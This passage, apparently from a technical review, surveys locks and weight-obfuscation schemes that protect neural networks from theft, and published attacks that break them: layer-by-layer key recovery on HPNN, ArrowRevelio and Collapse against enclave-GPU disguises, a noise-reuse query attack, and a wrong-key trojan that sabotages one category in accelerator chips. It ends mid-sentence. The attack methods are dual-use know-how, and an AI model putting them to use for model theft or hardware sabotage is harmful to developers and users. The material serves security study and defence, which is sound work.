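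A thief with the model file may not need a key. The owner encrypts each label once and uses the same three numbers for that label throughout training, because a network can't learn a code that keeps changing. A separate step randomises the network's output, but anyone who runs the file can skip that step. For CIFAR-10, the thief could then match each code to its category with about ten labelled photographs. Mu and colleagues don't discuss this attack. Their fine-tuning test retrained the network on encrypted labels, as the owner would, whereas a thief would use ordinary ones.

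EncryIP lets the owner trace leaks. The owner trains the network to answer one secret picture with a malformed code, which each customer's key decrypts differently. In tests, the decrypted result was enough to identify the right customer in 97% to 100% of cases. However, Mu and colleagues assume that customers don't collude. Two customers who compare their keys can work out how the owner generates them and make new keys that match no customer, or match a different one.

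### Searching for the key without a working device

A thief with labelled pictures can improve a guessed key step by step if a nearly correct key gives better accuracy than a bad one. In *IDEA* (2024), which hides a 1,024-bit key in the input picture, one wrong bit lowered accuracy by only about 4%, while 13 wrong bits lowered it by more than 40%. *IDEA* correctly argues that a key this long rules out trying every possibility, but a thief who already has most of the bits could correct the others one by one. For a thief who starts from a random key, with around 512 wrong bits, correcting a single bit may not improve accuracy.

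*Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) targets a network whose weights have only two possible values. The network is locked with a key from a physical unclonable function, a hardware fingerprint that SCCH also uses. The attacker guesses one key bit at a time, measures accuracy over many classifications, and keeps the value that does slightly better. The work therefore grows in proportion to the length of the key, instead of doubling with every bit. Over 100 locked versions of the network, the attack recovered 85% of the key and raised accuracy to 93%, compared with 96% for the original. It took a couple of minutes and didn't touch the hardware that produced the key.

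Kupek, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) had already warned, in *On the Difficulty of Hiding Keys in Neural Networks*, that designers of keyed networks often don't discuss whether the key stays secret. They attacked a network whose key was meant to protect it from malicious inputs, not from theft. With white-box access, they extracted key bits with relatively little effort on several models and datasets, and also from their own extensions of the scheme. The warning also matters for locks against theft, because MaungMaung and Kiya adapted their scrambling from defences against malicious inputs.

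### Where an HPNN neuron switches on

An attacker who also owns a licensed device can learn far more from HPNN's published weights. Li and colleagues assume that this attacker can read the architecture and the locked weights, and can use the device as an oracle by sending it any input and seeing the score or probability it gives to each category. The attacker can't open the chip and needs no training data.

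The neuron from before calculates 0.8x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1, which is zero when x₁ is 0.5 and x₂ is 1. If K is 1, the neuron negates the sum, which leaves zero unchanged. The points where the sum is zero form a straight line, and the neuron switches between silent and active on this line whatever its key bit is. The attacker can calculate the line from the public weights.

The key bit determines on which side of the line the neuron is active. Small changes to x₁ show this, with x₂ held at 1:

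| x₁ | Sum before any flip | Output if K = 0 | Output if K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | −0.008 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0 |

The attacker can't see the neuron's output, but can see whether the device's final scores change. K is 0 if the scores at 0.51 differ from those at 0.50, and 1 if the scores at 0.49 do.

In a real layer, the same step would also change the sums of other neurons. Suppose a second neuron calculates x₁ + x₂ − 1. If the attacker raises x₁ by 0.01 and lowers x₂ by 0.01, the second neuron's sum stays the same, while the first neuron's sum rises by 0.013. Any change in the answer must then come from the first neuron. For each neuron, the attacker looks for a step that changes only that neuron's sum by solving a set of linear equations.

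The attacker also needs a starting point on the neuron's boundary. To find one, they pick a random straight line through the space of inputs, calculate the neuron's sum at points along it, and close in on a place where the sum changes sign. This uses only the file, so it requires no queries.

Some neurons have no suitable direction. For example, if a layer has more neurons than the input has values, the attacker can't change every sum separately. Neurons that output zero in earlier layers make this worse, and in a randomly initialised network about half the neurons do so for any given input. For the remaining key bits, Li and colleagues replace each unknown sign with an adjustable number between −1 and 1. They keep the weights fixed and train these numbers until the copy's outputs are similar to the device's on random inputs. A positive number means K = 0, and a negative one means K = 1.

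A change in the neuron must also reach the output through an unbroken path of active neurons in the later layers. Such a path nearly always exists because most neurons feed many others.

### One layer at a time

The boundary of a neuron in the second layer depends on the first layer's output, and therefore on the first layer's key bits. It doesn't depend on key bits in the second layer or later, so the attacker can recover the first layer's bits, use them to calculate the boundaries in the second, and continue layer by layer. But one wrong bit in the first layer would put the calculated boundaries of the second in the wrong places, and the errors would spread to later layers.

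Li and colleagues use these boundaries to check each layer before starting the next. Between boundaries, the scores of a ReLU network change at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line. At a boundary, the rate changes, so a graph of the scores bends. After solving a layer, the attacker calculates where neurons in the next layer should switch on and queries the device at several points near each one. If the scores bend there, the solved key bits are probably correct. An input picture has hundreds or thousands of values, so an unrelated bend is very unlikely to lie at exactly the predicted place.

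A layer passes if the bends appear for most of the neurons checked. If it fails, the attacker flips the least certain bits, first one at a time and then in larger combinations, until the layer passes. The last hidden layer has no later boundaries to check, so the attacker compares the copy's outputs directly with the device's.

Li and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends with a correct key. The proof assumes that the check, a majority vote, is never wrong, and it allows up to 2ⁿ attempts for a layer with n key bits, so the experiments are better evidence that the attack is practical.

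### Twelve keys recovered

The attack was tried on four networks, with three key lengths each. The first two networks recognise handwritten digits, and the other two classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The wrong-key figures are averages over 16 random keys.

| Network | Key bits | Accuracy, correct key | Accuracy, wrong keys | Queries | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 32 | 98.1% | 27.6% | 156 | 0.18 |
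| | 64 | 98.1% | 10.4% | 252 | 0.25 |
| | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 |
| LeNet | 32 | 99.0% | 86.7% | 1,166 | 6.48 |
| | 64 | 99.0% | 49.9% | 1,262 | 7.49 |
| | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10.02 |
| ResNet-18 | 64 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 17,296 | 256 |
| | 128 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 28,096 | 347 |
| | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 1,247 |
| Vision Transformer | 64 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 12,864 | 954 |
| | 128 | 98.9% | 98.4% | 18,912 | 1,445 |
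| | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 6,705 |

The attack recovered every key bit in all twelve cases. In the smallest network, it used exactly three queries per key bit plus 60 more, which fits the three inputs needed to test each neuron. It recovered a 128-bit key with 444 queries in about a third of a second, while blind guessing would take up to 2¹²⁸ tries.

The attack succeeded because it recovered the key layer by layer. When Li and colleagues tried to learn the whole key at once from the device's answers, they recovered 87.6% of the 128-bit key in the smallest network, and with that key the network reached only 58.5% accuracy. On ResNet-18 and the transformer, they recovered between 54.6% and 58.6% of the bits, compared with 50% for random guessing.

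On these two larger networks, though, the lock hardly restricted anyone. ResNet-18 reached 94.9% to 95.2% accuracy with a random key, compared with 95.2% with the correct one. A thief would therefore gain little from recovering the exact key for ordinary use, but it would still interest someone who wants to find inputs that fool the original network.

The likely reason is the share of neurons that are locked. The smallest network has 320 hidden neurons, so a 128-bit key controls 40% of them. ResNet-18 has thousands, so a 196-bit key controls only a small share. The much larger losses that Chakraborty and colleagues measured suggest they locked more of each network.

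So the two digit classifiers were the only networks in the experiments that were both effectively locked and successfully attacked. A large network would need a much longer key before wrong keys disabled it, and Li and colleagues didn't test a key that long. There is some reason for caution about extending their results to longer keys, because going from 128 to 196 bits raised the number of queries more than fourfold for ResNet-18 and about fivefold for the transformer, and most of the time went on checking and correcting layers. The basic test of a neuron works equally well for any key length, so a longer key alone doesn't make HPNN safe. But it is still unclear how many queries and how much time an attack on a large, properly locked network would take.

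### Variants and repairs

Li and colleagues claim that the attack also defeats every similar lock they can foresee. If a lock multiplies a neuron's output by a secret number instead of flipping its sign, the attacker can move the multiplier into the next layer and look for its effect there. If the key changes one of a neuron's weights or its bias, only that neuron's boundary shifts, so the attacker can treat each neuron separately. Keys in the filters of an image classifier also have local effects.

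They support these claims with arguments, not experiments. The argument about multipliers is relevant to the scheme of Song and colleagues, which rescales parts of the network. With the correct key, that scheme lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100 by an average of only 0.01 percentage points. Song and colleagues test it against attackers who reverse-engineer the model by converting the file to another format, parsing its structure, or inferring the model from its behaviour. An attacker who combines the locked weights with chosen queries, as Li and colleagues do, is a harder test.

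The attack relies on ReLU's sharp switching point, and the transformer in the experiments was modified to use ReLU. Many current language models use smooth functions, which would need a different test. The attacker also has to see small changes in the scores, so the basic test would be much harder on a device that returned only the winning category.

Li and colleagues suggest moving the key bits into the arithmetic units of the accelerator chip. Each bit would then affect more of the output, and the bits would depend on one another, so the attacker couldn't solve for them separately. They leave the design to future work.

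*LLA*, the 2025 scheme for generative models, uses the same idea. In these models, a few large activations matter far more than the rest. An attacker with a working device can flip or mute one protected neuron at a time, see which changes damage the output most, and recover most of the model's performance from that small group. *LLA* therefore applies a rotation that spreads the large values over many positions. Each key bit then has a similar effect on quality, and that effect depends on the other bits, so a partly correct key should be much less useful. This doesn't prove that no exact attack exists, and HPNN also looked secure until someone examined its geometry.

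### Wrong keys as backdoors

Locks of this kind come from chip design, where engineers use logic locking against dishonest factories. They add key-controlled parts to a circuit and withhold the key from the factory so that it can't sell unauthorised working chips. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a factory can abuse the lock without learning the correct key. The factory makes extra chips, sets a carefully chosen wrong key and sells them. These chips work normally except on one category of input.

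This is possible because of an earlier attack on logic locking. An attacker with a working chip can use a logic solver to find inputs for which possible keys produce different outputs, query the chip with those inputs, and discard the keys whose outputs don't match the chip's. If each wrong key causes many errors, each query eliminates many keys. Designers responded with locks in which any wrong key causes errors on very few inputs. In two well-known designs with k-bit keys, a wrong key causes errors on 1 in 2ᵏ inputs.

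In a neural network accelerator, some wrong keys make a locked neuron give a badly wrong output, but only for a narrow range of values that depends on the key. If the neuron produces values in that range mainly for pictures of one category, the network fails on that category and little else. Xu and colleagues find such a key by training it like a weight while keeping all the real weights fixed.

They simulated three accelerators, each with one locked neuron, and chose two categories to sabotage on each. In the largest network, ResNeXt29, accuracy on the chosen category fell by 69.5 percentage points in one case and 78.6 in the other, while accuracy on the other categories fell by an average of 1.7 points. The damage was less selective in the smallest network, where sabotaging one digit also lowered accuracy on another by 22 points.

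To get past a face-recognition lock, a burglar needs the system to make a specific mistake and take them for someone it admits. When the attack tried to steer ResNet-18 towards a chosen wrong answer, that answer became only 1.15 percentage points more likely on average, because the factory controls when the error occurs but not how large it is.

Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that sabotaging a whole category isn't very stealthy. On a test with ten equally common categories, ResNeXt29's overall accuracy would drop by about nine points. A buyer might blame that on a poor chip, but testing each category separately would immediately reveal the sabotage.

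## Keeping the key in a secure enclave while a GPU does the arithmetic

A secure enclave can hide a lock's key from whoever controls the device. Running a whole large language model in the enclave is too slow, so designers split the work. The GPU multiplies by disguised weights, and the enclave, which holds the key, corrects the results.

### Why designers split large models

A language model spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. A layer's input X has one row for each token, which is a word or part of a word, and each column of the layer's weight matrix W holds the weights of one neuron. Multiplying X by W calculates every neuron's weighted sum for every token.

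Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, worked out how much memory and time this would take in an enclave. In the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3, the largest matrices have 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns. Each takes up 224 megabytes in the enclave's number format, while Arm TrustZone, an enclave technology common in phones, typically has 16 to 64 megabytes of protected memory. Newer server enclaves have many gigabytes but are still slow. On a server processor, multiplying by one such matrix per layer took more than 70 milliseconds a layer, or over two seconds per token for all 32 layers.

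*SpliTEE* (2026) traces the idea of splitting the work between an enclave and a GPU to Tramèr and Boneh, whose 2019 system Slalom protects the user's input. The enclave adds noise to the input, the GPU multiplies the noisy input by weights that its owner already knows, and the enclave removes the effect of the noise from the result. Locks on models have to hide the weights instead, because the thief owns the GPU.

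Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, write the condition for such a lock as

R(X·O(W)) = XW

The developer or the enclave applies O to disguise the weights, and the enclave applies R to correct the result. Together they must reproduce the original layer's output exactly. R must also take far less work than computing XW, or there is no benefit in giving the multiplication to the GPU.

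The safest way to disguise the weights requires too much computation in the enclave. Suppose the enclave adds a secret random number to every weight, so that the GPU holds W + M, where W is the original weights and M is the random numbers. If M is truly random and covers the whole range of possible numbers, it works like a one-time pad and the stored weights reveal nothing about W. For a query X, the GPU returns XW + XM, and the enclave has to subtract XM. But M is as large as W and has no pattern that would allow a shortcut, so calculating XM takes as long as calculating XW. The enclave can't calculate XM in advance, because X isn't available until the query arrives.

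### Four cheap disguises

Practical schemes use secrets with a simple structure. Zhou and colleagues examined seven of them and found that all were built from four operations. The last column of the table gives the number of multiplications the enclave needs to correct one token's results from a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Computing the full product would take about 16.8 million multiplications.

| Disguise | What the GPU holds | The enclave's correction | Multiplications |
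|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | The columns in a secret order | Puts the results back in order | 0 |
| Scaling | Each column multiplied by its own secret number | Divides each result by that number | 4,096 |
| Sparse additive mask | W with secret numbers added to a few weights | Subtracts the effect of those numbers | 1 per altered weight |
| Low-rank additive mask | W with multiples of a few secret vectors added to its columns | Subtracts the effect of those vectors | 8,192 per vector |

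The low-rank mask changes every weight but requires little computation in the enclave. If every column receives a multiple of the same secret vector v, the enclave multiplies the input by v once and reuses the result for all 4,096 columns. The mask's rank is the number of such vectors it uses.

TransLinkGuard (2024) uses reordering. TSQP (2025), which protects networks with coarsely rounded weights, uses scaling. Soter (2022) multiplies a whole layer by one secret number, which leaves the ratios between the layer's weights unchanged. LoRO (2025) uses a low-rank mask. *NNSplitter* alters only a few weights, which amounts to using a sparse mask.

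ShadowNet (2023), for image classifiers, reorders and scales the filters and adds a dense mask. The mask is practical because ShadowNet gives the GPU some information about it, which Zhou and colleagues consider a weakness. *SLIP* (2024) splits each weight matrix into two parts. The most sensitive part, which needs little arithmetic, stays on the secure processor, and the rest goes to the fast one. *SLIP* claims provable security with no loss of accuracy.

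The enclave's corrections can take up most of the running time even when they require little computation. Zhou and colleagues built a prototype that combines all four disguises and timed it on one block of BERT-Base, a text model with 110 million parameters. The block took 856 milliseconds, including about 5 for the GPU's work, 467 for the enclave's corrections, and 321 for moving data between the two. The prototype used Python and ordinary network sockets, so a polished version would be faster.

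### How TransLinkGuard locks a language model

A neuron multiplies each input by the weight in the same position, so inputs and weights have to be in the same order. For a neuron with weights 4, 1 and 3 and inputs 2, 5 and 1, the correct sum is 4·2 + 1·5 + 3·1 = 16. If the file holds the weights in the order 3, 4, 1, the same inputs give 3·2 + 4·5 + 1·1 = 27. Someone who knows the secret order can rearrange the inputs to 1, 2, 5 and get 16.

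TransLinkGuard does this throughout a language model. Each layer has an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. As Saini and colleagues describe the scheme, activations x enter a layer in a secret order π, and the file holds the attention weights in the matching order. Writing πᵀ for the operation that undoes π, the GPU calculates

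(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW

so the two orders cancel and attention works normally. The last matrix of the attention block puts its output back into the order π, which cancels again at the start of the feed-forward block.

Halfway through that block, the activations a are in their normal order, but the file holds the next matrix, W₃, in a different secret order ρ. Only the enclave can match them. It can't simply give the GPU the reordered activations, because anyone who compared them with a could read off the order. The enclave therefore adds random noise m before reordering, and the GPU calculates

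(a + m)ρ·ρᵀW₃ = aW₃ + mW₃

The enclave subtracts mW₃ and passes the result to the next layer in that layer's secret order. Without the enclave, activations and weights don't match in the first layer, and the errors spread through the rest of the network.

Several of TransLinkGuard's designers also worked on CoreGuard (2025), which likewise protects language models on users' devices. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) counts both among the lightweight locks that mainly scale and reorder weights.

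An attacker can't guess the order, since even 100 columns have more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders. But Zhou and colleagues complain that designers had mostly tested their disguises against a few obvious attempts to reverse them. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on AI that runs on users' devices and found a similar imbalance. Half of the defences concerned theft of intellectual property, but only about a quarter of the attacks did.

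### ArrowMatch compares directions

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attacks five of these lightweight locks. Its attack, ArrowMatch, assumes the developer adapted a public model, as many do. Adapting a model usually changes its weights only slightly, so each secret column remains similar to the public column it came from.

A column of weights can be drawn as an arrow. Suppose a public model has the columns p₁ = (3, 1) and p₂ = (1, 2), and adaptation changes them to w₁ = (3.1, 0.9) and w₂ = (0.9, 2.1). The lock doubles w₁, halves w₂ and swaps them, so the GPU holds (0.45, 1.05) and (6.2, 1.8). This changes the arrows' lengths and order but not their directions.

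The attacker measures this with cosine similarity, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds the products and divides by both vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Column on the GPU | Similarity to p₁ | Similarity to p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 1.05) | 0.664 | 0.998 |
| (6.2, 1.8) | 0.999 | 0.679 |

The first stored column clearly comes from p₂ and the second from p₁, which reveals the secret order. The match is even clearer in a real network, where two unrelated columns with 768 entries are nearly always close to right angles, with a typical similarity of about ±0.04. ArrowMatch then queries the working device for labelled examples and uses them to adjust the columns' lengths.

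### ArrowCloak turns the arrows, and ArrowRevelio turns them back

*Game of Arrows* also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions. It scales each column wᵢ by a secret number pᵢ, adds a secret multiple qᵢ of a vector v that all the columns share, and then reorders the columns:

stored column = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

ArrowCloak calculates v as a secret mixture of the layer's own columns, but this example uses an arbitrary vector, (−2, 3). The lock adds 2v to the scaled w₁ and subtracts v from the scaled w₂, so the GPU now holds (2.45, −1.95) and (2.2, 7.8). The first comes from w₂ but is more similar to p₁ (0.545 against −0.207), and the second comes from w₁ but is more similar to p₂ (0.982 against 0.562). ArrowMatch would therefore get both columns wrong. In the 2025 tests, the attack did little better against ArrowCloak than a thief could do without the stored weights.

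In August 2026, Liu and colleagues published ArrowRevelio, an attack on the shared vector v. Every stored column contains some large multiple of v, so the columns differ mostly along the direction of v. The attack estimates this direction with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In tests on the layers of three networks, the estimate was never more than 0.032 degrees from the true direction.

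The attacker then removes the part that lies along v from every stored and public column. A column with 768 entries keeps 767 dimensions, which is enough for matching, though in the two-dimensional example only a line would remain and the directions would be lost. ArrowRevelio matches all the columns at once, pairing each public column with exactly one stored column. It then estimates each column's scale and its multiple of v, and reverses both. It takes the weights from the GPU, not from the public model, so most of the developer's changes survive.

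| Model and task | Columns put in the right order | Original | Recovered | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, photographs in 100 categories | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, positive or negative film reviews | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, the same reviews | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, outlining polyps in medical images | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

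The "original" and "recovered" columns give accuracy, except in the last row, where they show how well the outlines overlap with the correct ones. Liu and colleagues also recovered every column's position (to within rounding) in two image generators. One of these draws emoji, and its recovered version produced the same main subjects as the original but with different details, such as accessories and backgrounds.

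ArrowRevelio sends no queries to the device and needs no training data, and it took about 12 seconds on BERT-Base. The older attack, ArrowMatch, needs labelled examples to fit the lengths of the columns, even though it targets a weaker lock.

### Why the link to Learning with Errors fails

ArrowCloak's designers argued that breaking it would mean solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard and on which several modern encryption schemes rely. In LWE, someone chooses a secret list of whole numbers s and publishes many pairs (a, b). Each a is a random list, and

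b = a·s + e (mod q)

where e is a small random error and "mod q" means that the result wraps around at q, like hours on a clock. Without the errors, anyone could find s with school algebra.

The designers noted that ArrowCloak's weights satisfy a similar equation:

public weights = stored weights × secret + (public weights − adapted weights)

The developer's changes, in the last bracket, correspond to the error in LWE. But a problem isn't hard just because it has the same form as LWE, since some problems of that form are easy. To show that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE is to solve, its designers would have had to prove that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve LWE. Liu and colleagues point out that the designers only rewrote ArrowCloak in the notation of LWE, which goes in the wrong direction.

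The rewriting also contains an arithmetic mistake. LWE uses whole numbers, so the designers multiply every matrix by a large factor Δ and round. The product of two matrices is then scaled by Δ², but the other terms are scaled only by Δ, so the two sides of the equation no longer match. LWE also needs a random public matrix and an independent error, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the same secret weights.

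ArrowCloak's designers had checked whether the developer's changes resemble the bell-shaped noise that LWE often uses. Liu and colleagues found this resemblance in all 73 layers they tested in BERT-Base, but ArrowRevelio still recovered every column's position. When they replaced the changes in a network with artificial bell-shaped noise, ArrowRevelio recovered 99.914% of the positions.

Chiang, Zingg and colleagues had already found a flaw in the argument in July 2026, in their paper on a scheme called MOSAIC. They observed that replacing the developer's changes with fresh random noise gives a result that can be told apart from the real one. They criticised the proof but didn't try to recover any weights.

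### More mask vectors

One possible repair is to use more shared vectors, so that removing them also removes more of each column. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-Base, whose mask vectors have 768 entries. The last column of the table compares the arithmetic needed for the enclave's correction with the arithmetic needed to run all the protected multiplications in the enclave.

| Mask rank | Columns put in the right order | Agreement with the original | Enclave's arithmetic |
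|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attack always found the rank automatically, because the strength of the variation drops sharply after the last mask vector. With 512 vectors removed, 256 dimensions remain, enough to match nearly all the columns. But the attacker can't separate the weights from the mask in the removed dimensions and has to fill them in from the public model, which loses the developer's changes there. At rank 512, agreement was no better than chance on the two-category task.

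By then, however, the enclave does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU, which defeats the purpose of the lock. The 48.05% may also overstate the protection, because ArrowRevelio uses no training data, and a thief who knows the correct order of the columns could retrain the recovered model on a few labelled examples.

### Collapse, an attack on all four disguises

Zhou and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether any combination of the four disguises could work. They proved that however often a designer applies them, and in whatever order, the result has the form

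(W + S + L)·D·Π

where S is a sparse mask, L a low-rank mask, D the scaling and Π the reordering. An attack on this general form therefore covers every cheap combination of the four. They call theirs Collapse.

One attack exploits the way many designs change the secret disguise every few rounds, a precaution meant to stop an observer from collecting information about any one disguise. The weights underneath stay the same, so the observer sees several disguised versions of one matrix.

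To match the columns of two versions of the matrix, the attacker takes 32 columns from each and counts how many independent directions the 64 columns contain. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns and each low-rank mask has rank 2, the count is 36, with one direction for each original column and two for each mask. Every column without a partner in the other set raises the count by one. The attacker swaps columns until the count reaches its minimum, then extends the match to the rest of the matrix.

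With four matched versions, the attacker can separate the weights from the low-rank masks, which keep changing. The attacker then compares the columns' directions with those in the public model, as in ArrowMatch, to find their original order. Any entry that differs unusually strongly from its public counterpart probably belongs to the sparse mask, so the attacker replaces it with the public value. Finally, the attacker corrects the columns' lengths and retrains the model on data labelled by querying the device, using at most 1% as much data as the original training.

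Zhou and colleagues tested this on four models. The table compares four attackers, who all have the same small set of labelled data. One retrains the public model and ignores the locked weights. Another has stolen the unlocked weights. The other two use Collapse, one against all four disguises combined and the other against a stronger lock that Zhou and colleagues propose.

| Model and task | Public model only | Unlocked weights | Collapse, all four disguises | Collapse, stronger lock |
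|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 68.44% | 90.44% | 90.62% | 53.40% |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 45.80% | 84.67% | 83.69% | 35.86% |
| BERT-Base, QNLI | 63.48% | 90.43% | 89.97% | – |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 58.20% | 93.16% | 93.36% | 59.97% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MNLI | 66.41% | 84.38% | 83.40% | 66.99% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, QNLI | 62.11% | 91.99% | 89.84% | 70.75% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 51.17% | 94.14% | 92.38% | 66.94% |
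| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 72.36% | 91.41% | 89.28% | 74.74% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, QNLI | 67.58% | 93.75% | 92.26% | 67.48% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 69.53% | 96.68% | 94.86% | 63.96% |

MNLI, QNLI and SST-2 are language tests. In SST-2, a model judges whether a film review is positive, and in the other two it judges how two pieces of text relate.

Even against all four disguises together, Collapse came within about two percentage points of the unlocked weights' accuracy in every case. The published locks resisted the attack no better. Average accuracy after the attack was 90.33% for ArrowCloak, 90.53% for TSQP, 90.54% for NNSplitter, 90.59% for TransLinkGuard and 90.63% for LoRO, compared with 91.11% for the unlocked weights. Most of these figures come from single runs, but the pattern is the same across all the models and locks.

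The results for the public model look low, because one per cent of SST-2 is about 670 reviews, and retraining BERT on that many usually gives well over 58% accuracy. A better-trained baseline would make the locked weights look less valuable to a thief, but the main finding would still hold: a thief with the locked weights does almost as well as one with the unlocked weights.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the disguise more often can weaken the lock, because it gives the attacker more versions to compare. Unlike ordinary ciphertext, each disguised version reveals something about the weights, and different versions can reveal different things.

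### Mixing columns together

All four disguises leave each column recognisable because they don't blend it with other columns. In the stronger lock, each stored column is a mixture of two original columns in secret proportions, and a second secret mixture scrambles the rows. The enclave applies a matching mixture to the inputs and undoes the mixing of the outputs. On the BERT-Base prototype, this took 903 milliseconds per block, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak.

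These weights gave the Collapse attack no advantage on average, since its accuracy was 62.23%, about the same as retraining the public model. But the attack did 16 points better than the public model for Qwen2.5-0.5B on SST-2, and 15 points worse for ViT-Base.

Zhou and colleagues state that they ran the existing attack without adapting it to the new lock, and they don't claim that the lock is secure in general. Their caution is justified, because ArrowCloak also defeated the attack it was designed against, and another attack broke it a year later.

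GroupCover (2024) had already mixed columns in groups. It chooses the groups by how close the columns are to each other, so Zhou and colleagues suspect that an attacker could use the public model to guess which columns belong together, but they didn't test this.

### Noise from a short list

The attack that Saini and colleagues published in February 2026 targets the noise in TransLinkGuard, not the disguise of its weights. The enclave has to subtract mW₃, the effect of the noise m on the matrix W₃. If the noise were random and fresh for every token, the enclave would have to multiply m by the whole matrix each time. In their test with fresh noise, using the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 and a prompt of 128 tokens, the first token of the answer took 187 seconds to appear.

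A shortcut brings this down to 3.61 seconds. Before the model runs, someone prepares a short list of noise vectors, for example ten, and calculates the effect of each on W₃. For each token, the enclave picks ten random numbers α₁ to α₁₀ and mixes the vectors:

m = α₁n₁ + … + α₁₀n₁₀

mW₃ = α₁(n₁W₃) + … + α₁₀(n₁₀W₃)

The enclave already has the products in brackets, so it can calculate the second line quickly. The list takes up 0.7 megabytes per layer instead of 224.

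The noise for a given layer looks different every time, but it always lies in the same ten dimensions out of 14,336. To find them, the attacker sends the enclave a vector of zeros. The enclave adds noise, reorders the result and returns it, so the attacker sees only noise. With slightly more than ten such answers, the attacker can work out all the noise the enclave can produce for that layer.

The attacker then sends a vector with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, and looks for where the 1 ends up. Suppose the vectors have three entries and the reordered noise is always a multiple of (1, 1, 0). The attacker sends (1, 0, 0) and gets back (5, 5, 1). Subtracting 5·(1, 1, 0) leaves (0, 0, 1), so the secret order moves the first entry to the third position. The attacker can recover the whole order with one query for each position.

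This took 14,346 queries and about 6.2 minutes for one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, and about 101 minutes for one layer of a 405-billion-parameter model. At 6.2 minutes per layer, all 32 layers of the smaller model would take a little over three hours, or longer if the second secret order in each layer takes additional time. The reconstructed model scored 82.34% on a test of school mathematics, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the enclave.

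A longer list of noise vectors doesn't help much, because the attack time grows only in proportion to the list's length, and an enclave with 128 megabytes has room for at most about 56 vectors per layer. Mixing a random selection of the vectors each time also failed, because the noise still stays within the same dimensions.

Saini and colleagues attacked their own simulations of the protocols, not working products. They claim that a large language model would be impractically slow without this shortcut, but not that TransLinkGuard was published with it. A version that generated fresh noise would resist this attack.

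Soter and TSQP use such a list for a different purpose, to check that the GPU hasn't tampered with the results. They add test inputs, whose correct answers are known, to the GPU's work. The tests are mixtures of ten prepared inputs, so an attacker can learn to recognise them, answer them correctly and alter the other results. Saini and colleagues demonstrated this attack in a simulation of Soter.

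*SLIP* also adds noise to activations and subtracts a prepared correction. It has the same weakness if it mixes old noise instead of preparing new noise for every use.

### What each attack needs

| Attack | Public base model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ArrowMatch | Yes | Labelled examples from the device |
| ArrowRevelio | Yes | None |
| Collapse | Yes | Up to 1% of the training data; several disguised versions of the same weights if the lock uses a low-rank mask |
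| Precomputed noise | No | The ability to send chosen vectors to the enclave |

ArrowRevelio needs the public model that the protected model was built from. Liu and colleagues tried it on a GPT-2 model, using a public model with the same architecture that had been trained separately. The attack put only 0.09% of the columns in the right order, and accuracy fell to 51.83%, about chance. Attackers can tell when they have the wrong public model, because the columns match far more clearly with the right one. Huang and colleagues also showed that attackers can often identify the public model behind an app.

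A developer who trains a model from scratch, and never publishes an earlier version, is therefore safe from the three attacks that compare directions. Many of the most valuable models meet these conditions. Heavy retraining of a public model might also help, but the test models had changed little. BERT-Base and GPT-2, for example, had each gone through their new training data only three times. The attack on precomputed noise works regardless of where the model came from.

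All four attacks assume a perfect enclave. The thief uses only the numbers that the GPU receives by design, so a better enclave wouldn't stop any of them. Some recent server GPUs have protected modes that would hide these numbers, but most phones and home computers lack such modes.

### MOSAIC and the price of stronger masks

MOSAIC, the July 2026 scheme by Chiang, Zingg and colleagues, also sends masked weights to untrusted GPUs. According to a short summary on zkSecurity, a discussion site, it can run models with around 70 billion parameters, and its security rests on LWE and a related problem. Basing masks on such a problem is a way around the dilemma of the fully random mask, because the mask has enough structure for a correction that takes little computation, but finding that structure should be as hard as solving the problem. ArrowCloak's designers claimed this too, so the value of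 MOSAIC depends on whether its proof shows that any method of finding the structure would also solve the underlying problem.

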